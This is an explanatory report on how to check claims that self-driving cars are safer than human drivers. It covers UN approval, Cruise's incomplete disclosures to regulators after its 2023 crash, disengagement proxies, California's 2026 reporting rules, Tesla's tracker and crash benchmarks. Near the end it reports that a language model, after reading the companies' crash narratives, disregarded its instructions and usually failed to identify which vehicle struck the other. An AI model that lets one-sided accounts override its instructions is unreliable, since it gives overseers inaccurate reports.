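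Most countries that apply UN vehicle regulations do so under a 1958 treaty, which requires a government authority to approve each type of vehicle. The authority, or a testing body it designates, examines the manufacturer's evidence, and a manufacturer that refuses to provide it gets no approval. The United States has not joined the treaty and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Member countries get six months to object to a new regulation, so this one can't take effect before late December 2026.

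The audit matters a lot because the regulation sets few fixed tests. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied less on pass/fail criteria than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use, according to a session report by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The UN regulation also comes closer than the TÜV SÜD audits to a comparison with people. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes an earlier draft that required a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". That is a higher standard than the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. But police records don't give a separate crash rate for competent and careful drivers, so an authority would have to judge from the safety case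 whether a system met the standard. Approval would be an informed opinion that the car drives well enough, and a company claiming its car is ten times safer would still need crash data.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's crash on 2 October 2023 is the best-documented example of regulators depending on a company's own account. A human-driven Nissan knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

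Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told officials about the crash. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day. Cruise planned to play them a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Its disclosures went as follows:

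| Date | Disclosure | What it revealed about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | Video meeting with NHTSA | Nothing: the video stopped before that point and nobody mentioned it |
| 3 October, midday | Meeting with the DMV | Nobody mentioned it, and the two sides disagree about which video Cruise played |
| 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | Full video sent to NHTSA at its request | Visible |
| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | First written report to NHTSA | Omitted |
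| 3 October | Meeting with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Discussed in full, according to Cruise employees |
| 10 October | Ten-day report to NHTSA | Omitted, with a statement that there were "no updates" |
| 13 October | Full video sent to the DMV | Visible |
| 3 November | 30-day report to NHTSA | Included, after General Motors urged it |

NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing the cars' behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise employees insisted they had played the full video at the DMV meeting, though the internet connection had faltered. DMV officials remembered the video ending when the car first stopped. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer did not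 establish which account was correct.

Journalists learned even less. On the night of the crash, Cruise staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know this was false, but Cruise continued to give the media an incomplete account after it found out.

Some of this was poor procedure that an audit of Cruise's processes could have caught. Cruise let a paralegal decide whether the ten-day report needed new information, and required a second person to review it only if he decided it did. He had not known about the dragging when he filed the first report. Before filing the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for updates, but he misunderstood a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition and filed the same account again.

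### What later reviews of Cruise found

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings, but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intentionally misled regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.

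The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a company may accept a charge in a settlement for many reasons. But anyone who read only the report Cruise commissioned would have had a more favourable view of its conduct.

In a separate settlement, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. By then Cruise had amended four other crash reports to add missing details. For at least two years, it also had to tell NHTSA how many vehicles it ran, how far they drove, which software updates might affect their driving and which benchmarks it used to measure safety. NHTSA could evidently demand the data needed to check a safety claim, but it did so only after it had caught the company omitting details from crash reports.

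The engineering failures received less attention. Cruise had also commissioned a technical analysis from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, but both it and Quinn Emanuel treated the company's wider safety practices as outside their scope. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together an account of the failures from the two reports:

- The robotaxi kept accelerating while the pedestrian crossed its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.
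- Its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not consider that they might collide.
- She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the impact, but the car did not send a braking command for another half-second.
- The car mistook the impact for a side collision. It moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote worker could assess the scene.
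- A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car.

Exponent identified no hardware or software faults, which means the parts worked as intended but the design could not handle the situation. An inspector looking only for broken components would have missed that flaw. In a good safety case review, a reviewer might have asked what the car would do if it lost track of someone it had just hit.

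But Cruise's staff might have dismissed the question. According to Koopman, they described tracking a pedestrian through this crash in terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical." An outside auditor could have challenged that attitude, but nobody can know whether an auditor would have thought of this scenario before it happened.

### Why companies withhold data

Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed 12 people who worked with crash and near-crash data, each at a different organisation. They recognised that sharing the data would have benefits. One complained that it was wasteful for many companies to drive cars around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Most already blurred faces and had other ways to protect people's identities, so privacy was not the main obstacle.

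They worried much more about what the data would reveal about their companies' work. A dataset of dangerous events shows how the company defines danger, how it builds its machine-learning systems and where its cars fail. It can also expose the company or its drivers to legal liability. One interviewee's team looked for serious collisions with cyclists and motorcyclists by searching for people lying on the ground. A competitor with that data could copy the method without paying for the research. Another interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people to label data.

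Twelve people recruited through the researchers' professional networks can't represent the whole industry, and most were engineers or researchers, not the executives and lawyers who would decide what to release. Still, their explanation fits what companies do. Waymo, for example, publishes mileage and crash outcomes but not its sensor logs.

The interviewees' concerns are a reason to show sensor data only to someone bound by confidentiality, but they are a poor reason to keep mileage secret. A rival could learn a good deal from a thousand labelled near misses, but almost nothing about a company's software from the number of miles its cars drove in Phoenix last month. Waymo's disclosures have not prevented it from expanding.

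### Data held by an intermediary

Companies can also give sensitive data to an organisation that analyses it and releases only the results. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that universities could do this for self-driving cars, and several of their interviewees were more willing to share with academics than with competitors. The researchers point to aviation, whose reporting systems avoid punishing people who report, use standard formats and have clear rules about who controls the data.

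American aviation has used intermediaries for decades. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before passing the information on. NASA cannot punish them, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Airlines also pool flight data and staff reports through an FAA programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, analyses the pooled data, so airlines can learn about hazards that others have met without seeing each other's records.

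MITRE does similar work for carmakers in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which also includes NHTSA. The carmakers tell MITRE which driver-assistance features each vehicle has, and MITRE matches the vehicles with police crash reports from the states. The partnership has found that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the rear-end crashes in which the equipped car would have hit the one in front.

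This method would solve one of the problems with Tesla's figures. Police record a fatal crash whether or not the car transmits its data, so an intermediary with a list of Tesla's vehicles could find severe crashes that Tesla's telemetry missed. The intermediary would still need the company's logs to establish whether FSD had been on.

But these programmes pool data partly to protect the companies that contribute. A combined result for all carmakers can show that emergency braking works, but not whether one company's advertisement is true. For outsiders to check a safer-than-human claim, participants would have to let the intermediary publish each company's results by name, and companies with poor results would have a reason not to join. Regulators could avoid that problem by making participation a condition of a permit.

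### Who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Smith (2024) observed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about General Motors' own. But the firm criticised Cruise's leaders harshly, and the Justice Department counted the investigation and its publication in Cruise's favour. So a review a company pays for can uncover damaging facts, especially when prosecutors and regulators are watching.

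Auditors would have less incentive to please the company they audit if a regulator chose them and charged the company. Approval under the UN regulation partly works this way. Manufacturers usually pay for the testing, but they must use a body that a government authority has designated, and the authority makes the final decision.

A narrow scope can make even an honest audit uninformative. Quinn Emanuel had full access to Cruise's employees and documents, but its task was to examine communications, so it offered no opinion on whether the cars were safe. TÜV SÜD's audits covered programmes and standards, but a customer who sees the words "independent audit" could easily assume that someone had checked the crash figures. For a safer-than-human claim, the scope should at least include the mileage, the completeness of the crash list and the rule for attributing crashes to the software. An auditor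 who also reviews the safety case should be free to investigate a hazard using records that the company did not select.

Who controls publication also matters. Cruise released Exponent's analysis with so many redactions that, as Smith pointed out, even the number of camera views was blacked out. Waymo's 2025 announcement lists the standards the company met and mentions no weaknesses. A company that can keep bad results private will publish mostly good ones, and readers can't tell how many audits it commissioned or abandoned. It could address this by announcing each audit and its scope before the work starts and giving the auditor the right to publish the conclusions, including any failures. The company could still ask the auditor to remove trade secrets, as long as the auditor had the final say on what counts as one.

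## Whether disengagements and other warning signs can stand in for crashes

Outsiders who don't have an auditor's access, and can't wait for the hundreds of millions of miles of driving needed for evidence about deaths, often count a more frequent event. For self-driving cars, that has usually been disengagements, or switches from automated to human driving during testing. In California in 2020, Waymo's test cars had one every 29,945 miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, a fleet would have 96 disengagements in 2.9 million miles, enough to measure the rate to within 20%. Measuring a death rate that precisely takes 8.8 billion miles.

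### The condition a proxy must meet

A disengagement harms nobody, so it is useful only as a proxy, a measure that stands in for harm. A good proxy has a known relation to harm, and the relation stays the same across companies and over time. For disengagements, the relation is roughly:

crashes per mile without a test driver = *d* × *k* + *m*

Here *d* is the number of disengagements per mile, *k* is the share of them that prevented a crash, and *m* is the number of crashes per mile that happened despite the test driver. California's disengagement reports gave *d* and its crash reports give *m*, but neither gives *k*.

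The value of *k* matters a great deal. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the lowest disengagement rate of any company in California in 2019 as 76 per million miles, and the crash rate for American cars in 2018 as about 4.7 per million miles. If one disengagement in 16 prevented a crash, the company's cars would have crashed at least as often without test drivers as human-driven cars did. If only one in 160 did, and few crashes happened even with test drivers, the company's cars would have crashed about a tenth as often as human-driven cars.

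An outsider can rank companies without knowing *k*, as long as it is the same for all of them. Checking a claim that a system is safer than humans requires the value of *k*, because people driving ordinary cars have no disengagements to compare.

### California's disengagement reports

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required a company to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, the company's annual report gave the type of road, the cause, and whether the software or a person had ended automated driving. The report also gave each car's monthly mileage.

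Anyone could rank the companies by dividing each one's miles by its disengagements. In a 2019 Verge article, *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, Hawkins called the reports the public's "best glimpse" of the testing. The Verge headlined its article on the next year's reports *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*.

Researchers also used the disengagement figures. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) modelled disengagements of Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox cars, explaining that it is often hard to determine who is responsible for a crash. As recently as 2026, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* called disengagement reports one of the most reliable public sources on how self-driving cars improve over time.

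Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the 2025 reports to question a robotaxi that Nuro was developing with Uber and Lucid. Nuro had reported 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, or one every 646 miles. But when the California DMV released those reports in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), it warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

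Companies did not all count the same events. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, some left out manual disengagements they considered unnecessary. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) adds that before 2018 some companies did not clearly separate disengagements started by the software from those started by the driver. Even the DMV later described its rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones, although its text was much narrower.

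Companies also tested in different places. The reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets. A company could improve its figure by moving its cars to quiet suburbs. It could also test its least reliable software in another state, because the reports covered only public roads in California.

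Test drivers' caution could matter even more. In this invented example, Company A tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, and Company B tells its drivers to wait until they are sure:

| Per million miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 100 | 20 |
| Share that prevented a crash | 2% | 25% |
| Crashes prevented | 2 | 5 |
| Crashes despite the driver | 0.1 | 0.5 |
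| Crashes if nobody had supervised | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Without test drivers, Company B's cars would crash more than two and a half times as often as Company A's, even though Company B drives 50,000 miles per disengagement and Company A only 10,000. Company B could raise its figure further by telling its drivers to wait another second before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous without making the software any safer.

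The reports could still prompt useful questions. If a test driver takes over every few hundred miles, either the driver is very cautious or the software isn't ready, and a regulator can ask the company which explanation is right.

### Waymo's simulation of what would have happened

A company can estimate *k* by simulating what its car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained drivers at the wheel. All five authors worked for Waymo. The simulation had four steps:

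1. They ran the software version that had been in the car, using its recorded speed, position and sensor data, to predict its path for a few seconds after the disengagement.
2. They checked whether that path overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it did, they replaced the recorded path with a prediction from a model of how people try to avoid collisions.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact and what the car had hit.

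The third step matters because other people react to what a car does. Suppose a Waymo slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and its human driver takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never has to brake. If a simulation kept the Waymo slowing but had the car behind repeat its recorded path, it would show a rear-end crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

Schwall and colleagues found 47 contacts, of which 29 were simulated and 18 were real. One of the real contacts came from a further 65,000 driverless miles. Eight of the 47 were severe enough to deploy an airbag in at least one vehicle. Five of those were simulated, so counting only real crashes would have left out more than half of the most serious events.

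Those eight events equal a rate of 1.3 per million miles (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.6). Waymo's current human benchmark, which covers more cities, is about 1.6. So even with the simulated crashes included, the study could not show whether Waymo's 2019 software was safer than human drivers.

More than 99.9% of disengagements in the study led to no simulated contact. That implies more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. The count is high because the study included every time automated driving ended, for any reason. In Waymo's 2020 figures for California, disengagements were over a hundred times rarer. The places and years differ, but most of the gap probably comes from how disengagements were defined.

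Outsiders can't repeat the study because Waymo didn't publish the sensor recordings, the 2019 software or its own model of human reactions with the paper. They can read descriptions of the contacts and see diagrams of the most serious ones, but they can't check whether any of the thousands of disengagements that Waymo judged harmless would have led to a crash.

The results also depend on assumptions. In one simulated crash, a car travelling the wrong way hit a stationary Waymo at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the wrong-way driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. Their model gave only one response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. They acknowledge that it could have produced false crashes or missed real ones. An auditor with access to Waymo's records could rerun the simulations under other assumptions. The value of *k* would still apply only to that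 software and those drivers, so Waymo would have to estimate it again whenever either changed.

### California's new measures

California abolished the disengagement reports in the same April 2026 regulations that introduced its safety-case rule. The California DMV said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had argued that drivers often disengage the system for routine reasons unrelated to a failure. Their criticism was sound, though they also had an interest in ending an unflattering ranking.

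California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the replacements for test cars, and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains what companies must report once their cars are in commercial use:

| Measure | What companies report | During testing | In commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the car driving reliably | Monthly, if there is a test driver | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
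| Immobilisations | A driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs human help | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Monthly | Not required |
| Mileage | Miles driven in automated mode | Monthly | Quarterly |

**System failures** exclude the routine takeovers that inflated some companies' disengagement counts. Companies must also report a failure even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed. But as with disengagements, companies can count differently, because each has to decide whether a malfunction caused the takeover. If the software works as designed but steers towards a pedestrian, one company might call that a malfunction and another might not. Exponent found no hardware or software faults in the Cruise car that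 dragged a pedestrian, so a narrow definition of malfunction could leave out some of the most dangerous errors.

**Immobilisations** are partly a harm in themselves. Companies must say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks, and a stuck car is hard to hide because bystanders can often see it. But the count can mislead as a proxy for crashes, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure will get stuck more often than one that keeps driving, yet may hit fewer people. The Cruise car would have done less harm if it had stayed where it first stopped.

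**Hard braking** has the clearest definition because it depends on physical measurements, not anyone's opinion of why the car braked. An outsider could also measure it in human-driven cars to create a benchmark. But a car may brake hard because of its own mistake or because another driver cut in front of it, and a car that fails to notice a pedestrian may not brake at all. Companies must name the type of object that triggered the braking, or say that the system recognised none. A rise in hard braking with no recognised object would be a useful warning of false alarms.

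The DMV narrowed the braking rule after companies complained that it would include harmless manoeuvres. Its 35-mph threshold excludes many city streets, but almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less. The mileage reports don't separate roads by speed limit, so outsiders can't calculate hard-braking events per mile on the roads the rule covers.

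**Mileage** is the most valuable part of the new rules. It is a measure of exposure rather than a substitute for crashes. Companies must also give the DMV the full crash reports they file under the SGO for crashes in California. With the mileage and the reports, the DMV can calculate crash rates for every company it licenses, including those whose mileage IIHS couldn't obtain.

### When reporting started and what will be public

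Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The last disengagement reports ended in November 2025, which apparently leaves almost nine months of test driving that neither system covers.

The new reports go to the DMV, but the sections of the regulations that require them don't oblige the DMV to publish them. A 2024 bill, summarised in LegiScan's *CA AB3061*, would have made the DMV publish reports of this kind in an open electronic format, but it did not become law. The DMV could still choose to publish them, as it did with disengagement reports. If it doesn't, the public will have less information than before, even though the new reports are a better measure than disengagements.

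The rules may also change. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the California Teamsters union has promised legal action against them, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn or negate them.

### Tesla owners' intervention logs

California's disengagement reports never covered Tesla's supervised FSD, because it is a Level 2 system. Tesla owners have filled some of the gap with the FSD Community Tracker, a website where volunteers log occasions when they take over driving. A disengagement counts as "critical" if the driver acted for safety, for example to avoid a crash or to stop the car from running a red light. Taking over because the car was in the wrong lane counts as "non-critical".

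The tracker recorded one critical disengagement about every 340 miles for the latest version of FSD in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Musk has cited the tracker as proof of progress while refusing to share Tesla's own data. The type of road greatly affects the result. In January 2025, the site's owner told Fortune (2025) that in city driving alone, there was a critical intervention every 40 miles for the version Musk was then praising.

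The figures can also swing widely when there are few drives. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a 2026 blog post based on records from 387 volunteers, examined a sharp fall in Tesla's figure with the release after version 14.1, which had averaged 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement. That high average came from a small number of drives by early users, so the fall was weak evidence that the software had become much worse. The share of drives without a critical disengagement barely changed between the two releases, and volunteers who had logged critical disengagements on both version 13 and version 14 did slightly better on 14.

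A larger problem is that the tracker's disengagement rate improved far more than Tesla's crash rate. The blog post gives 395 miles per critical disengagement for version 13.2.9 and about 1,950 for version 14 in June 2026, a fivefold improvement. Tesla's European dashboard works out to one major crash per 5.0 million miles with FSD for January to October 2025, and the blog post quotes a later Tesla figure of one per 5.3 million, only 6% better. The number of critical disengagements per major crash therefore fell from about 12,700 to about 2,700.

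Several things could explain this. Drivers may be catching a smaller share of the software's errors as they come to trust it more, or the volunteers' results may have improved more than other owners' did. Tesla's later figure may also include months before version 14. Whatever the reason, the relation between the proxy and harm has not been stable enough to convert one into the other.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, also found no sign of a large improvement in the federal crash reports. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla's driver-assistance systems had 950 crashes with airbag deployments, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles. This may be partly because drivers now use FSD more in cities, since the share of its miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%.

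*The Tracker Shows a Collapse* nevertheless uses the tracker to forecast that FSD will match Waymo's earlier standard around 2031. It sets that standard at about 30,000 city miles between disengagements, the level at which it says Waymo removed its safety drivers. The forecast compares the judgements of Tesla volunteers with those of a company's professional test drivers, so it has little value even if the trend continues.

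Tesla may have made the logs harder to interpret. In 2026 it added a counter to the car's screen that shows how far FSD has driven since the last human intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. A driver who wants to keep the count going has a reason to wait before taking over. If drivers do wait, they will disengage less often and may crash more, as Company B's drivers did in the invented example.

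### Independent road tests

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by riding in the car and recording its errors themselves. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reports on a study in which FSD overtook bicycles, exceeded speed limits and misidentified road signs. Such observations can reveal specific faults that a crash count would not show, and they don't depend on the manufacturer's records.

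Counting an AI system's driving errors doesn't show that it is safer than humans, because people also speed and misread signs. Testers would need to watch human drivers on the same routes and score them by the same rules. They would also need to weight errors by severity, since driving slightly over the limit on an empty road is far less dangerous than passing a cyclist too closely.

A road test is better suited to comparing versions of the same software. Suppose the old version is known to make a certain error once every 100 miles. By the same formula used for deaths, testers would need only about 1,240 miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had halved the error rate. A consumer group could drive that far in a few weeks, on fixed routes and with written rules for when to intervene. The group would learn whether the new version made that error less often, but it would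 need crash data to learn how many crashes the change prevented.

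## Which human drivers and which crashes the system is compared with

The choice of human benchmark can determine whether a system looks safer than people, even when the crash counts and mileage are accurate. During Cruise's pilot in San Francisco, its driverless cars had 58.6 crashes per million miles. Uber drivers in the city reported 15.5 per million, so by that benchmark Cruise's cars crashed nearly four times as often as people. Cruise preferred a benchmark based on people driving leased ride-hail cars fitted with recording equipment. Those drivers had 64.9 crashes per million miles, so by that benchmark Cruise's cars crashed 10% less often than people.

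Both benchmarks are probably biased. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* objects that the higher figure relied on assumptions that made human drivers look worse than they were. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, all Waymo employees, point out in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025) that ride-hail companies report crashes to California without standard rules, so the Uber figure probably leaves out many minor ones. Cruise had to report its minor crashes. The figures therefore can't show whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often than ride-hail drivers.

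### Crashes that never reach the police

Most benchmarks start from police records, which miss a large share of human crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with a non-fatal injury are never reported to the police. Robotaxi companies had to report nearly every crash, at least until the 2025 amendment to NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO). Comparing the two sets of records directly therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

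The IIHS data show how much depends on the correction. IIHS dropped most of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor to compare with police records. An analyst could instead keep them all, which gives 7.4 per million miles, and add the human crashes that the police never recorded. The human rate of 4.06 consists of 1.49 crashes with a non-fatal injury, 0.02 with a death and 2.55 with no known injury. The analyst divides each part by the share of such crashes that reach the police:

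2.55 / (1 − 0.60) + 1.49 / (1 − 0.32) + 0.02 = 8.6 crashes per million miles

Waymo's cars now look 13% safer than people instead of 83% more dangerous. But other estimates of under-reporting give other answers:

| Human crashes assumed missing from the records | Corrected human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate of 7.4 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 83% higher |
| 48% of property-damage crashes, 24% of injury crashes | 6.9 | 8% higher |
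| 60% and 32% | 8.6 | 13% lower |
| 84% and 32% | 18.2 | 59% lower |

The second row uses older NHTSA estimates quoted in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021). The 84% comes from a study that recorded ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors. With the injury correction held at 32%, Waymo's cars look safer than people only if more than 51% of property-damage crashes go unreported. NHTSA's current estimate is not far above that, and it relies partly on a telephone survey with no minimum amount of damage.

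The result also depends on how small a bump counts as a crash. Kusano and colleagues found that about half of Waymo's reported crashes in its first 7.1 million driverless miles changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. People may not remember such contacts when surveyed. If half of the 372 crashes were that light and the analyst excluded them, Waymo's rate would be 57% below the human rate on NHTSA's current estimates. Kusano and colleagues compared all crashes with any damage and called the result inconclusive for this reason.

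More serious crashes make a better benchmark because people report a larger share of them. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) recommends using crashes with airbag deployments, serious injuries or deaths, and applies no correction for unreported ones. Police records still miss many severe injuries. When San Francisco's health department compared police and hospital records, it found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists severely injured in crashes. Leaving those injuries out makes human drivers look safer than they are, so an uncorrected comparison works against the company's claim.

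Tow-aways are also serious enough for people to report, but they make a poor benchmark for robotaxis. A person can often drive a car home with a broken sensor, but a robotaxi may need a tow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* counts 791 crashes in the federal data in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. If any tow makes a crash count as serious, the share of crashes that involve backing is about ten times as high for driverless cars as for human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, no backing crashes remain.

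### Cities, roads and units

A national benchmark can make a robotaxi fleet look more dangerous or safer than it is compared with local drivers. In 2022, human drivers on San Francisco's surface streets (all roads except freeways) had 3.98 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, against 1.21 nationally. A fleet with the same crash rate as the city's drivers would look more than three times as dangerous as the average American driver. In Los Angeles, human drivers had 3.39 police-reported crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.10 nationally, so a fleet that matched local drivers would look 17% safer than the national average. Some of the Los Angeles gap may be due to missing data, because some Californian police forces report only some of their property-damage crashes to the state, or none.

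State reporting rules also differ. Drivers must report crashes that cause at least $300 of damage in Arizona and at least $1,000 in California, while in Pennsylvania the threshold is damage that leaves a vehicle needing a tow.

Crash rates also depend on the type of road. Passenger vehicles crash more often per mile on surface streets than on all roads combined, by 19% nationally and 33% in San Francisco. The national death rate in 2023 was 2.7 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A benchmark that covers all roads therefore understates the safety of a robotaxi that stays on city streets and overstates the safety of a system used mostly on freeways, such as Tesla's FSD. Freeways need local benchmarks too, because Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix.

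Analysts can also mismatch units by comparing the number of robotaxis that crashed with the number of human crashes, rather than the number of human-driven vehicles that crashed. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would then appear 78% more dangerous. Scanlon and colleagues name five earlier studies that made this mistake.

A rate per trip would be closer to what a passenger wants to know, but calculating it requires the number of trips that robotaxis and human drivers make over similar distances. It also makes robotaxis look worse than a rate per mile does, because each trip has to include a share of the miles driven empty between passengers.

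### Matching the streets a robotaxi uses

Even within one city, people and robotaxis drive in different places. Suppose human drivers crash eight times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. They average 3.2 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does 60% of its driving downtown, people driving in the same places would crash 5.6 times per million miles. A fleet with four crashes per million miles would look 25% worse than the city average, but its crash rate would be 29% lower than that of people driving in the same places.

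Waymo has made this adjustment since October 2024. It averages the human crash rates in its map cells, each about half a square mile, in proportion to its own mileage:

benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

In the data to July 2024, this adjustment raised the human benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes, 22% for police-reported crashes and 29% for injury crashes. That favoured Waymo, but the adjustment would not always do so. In San Francisco, Waymo first tested in areas where people crashed less often than the county average. After it opened a commercial service across the county, the benchmark for its streets rose to more than 30% above that average, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Using the county average throughout would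 therefore have been too lenient on Waymo at first and too strict later.

The weighting doesn't account for several differences in driving conditions. A cell can contain both a busy avenue and a quiet lane, and the method does not separate them. The underlying research also includes an adjustment for time of day, but Waymo doesn't apply it to its published figures. Waymo doesn't adjust those figures for weather either, although its early service stopped in heavy rain, thick fog and blowing sand while people kept driving.

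Rain can't explain much of Waymo's advantage. In the IIHS study, 4.9% of the human crashes happened on wet roads. Removing all of those crashes from the benchmark while keeping the miles people drove on wet roads would reduce Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%.

### Counting only the crashes a system caused

A robotaxi that never caused a crash would still be in many, because other drivers would run into it. If it avoided other people's mistakes no better than a person does, its overall crash rate would be about half the human rate. Some analysts therefore count only the crashes that each driver caused. Cruise's *human ridehail crash rate benchmark* assumes that human drivers are mainly responsible for half of their crashes, which lowers its benchmark from 64.9 to 32.5 crashes per million miles.

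Counting only crashes to which the driver was the main contributor would greatly improve Waymo's result. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's driverless cars were the main contributor to five of their 64 police-reportable crashes and possibly to another five. Ten crashes in 50 million miles is 0.2 per million, while half the human rate is about 2.0, so Waymo's reduction would rise from 68% to 90%. Failing to halve the human rate would wrongly give 95%.

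Deciding who caused a crash is difficult, and IIHS had to rely on narratives that the companies wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* tested how such narratives can affect a reader's judgment by giving them to a language model. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. After reading the companies' accounts, the model identified the automated vehicle as the striking party in only seven of them, although its instructions were to use the points of contact alone. Human readers may do better, but outsiders should treat a count of crashes the system caused as weaker evidence than a count of all its crashes.

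Counting only the crashes where a car was legally at fault can also miss driving errors. A car that brakes sharply for no reason may not be at fault when someone hits it from behind, but a better driver would not have braked. A count of all crashes includes crashes like this.

### Newer cars and better drivers

Comparing new cars with the whole American fleet overstates the AI system's safety advantage, but the size of this bias varies. In the Swiss Re study of insurance claims, restricting the benchmark to recent models reduced Waymo's advantage by only two percentage points, but vehicle age may matter much more in Tesla's comparison with the national average.

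The average driver is also an easy standard because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Goodall estimated how much less often people crash without those handicaps, using a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over about 30 million miles. Drivers were sober, rested, attentive and cautious in about 18.7% of the driving, but only 12.3% of the crashes happened then. Their crash rate at those times was therefore about two thirds of the average (0.123 / 0.187).

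Nearly all of that improvement came from paying attention. Attentive drivers crashed 33% less often than average, while excluding drunk drivers lowered the rate by only 0.5%. But most crashes in the data were minor, and alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If the benchmark left out those fatal crashes but kept all the miles, the deaths expected over Waymo's mileage would fall from about 3 to 1.7. So a benchmark of sober drivers would hardly change a comparison of minor crashes but could considerably change a comparison of deaths.

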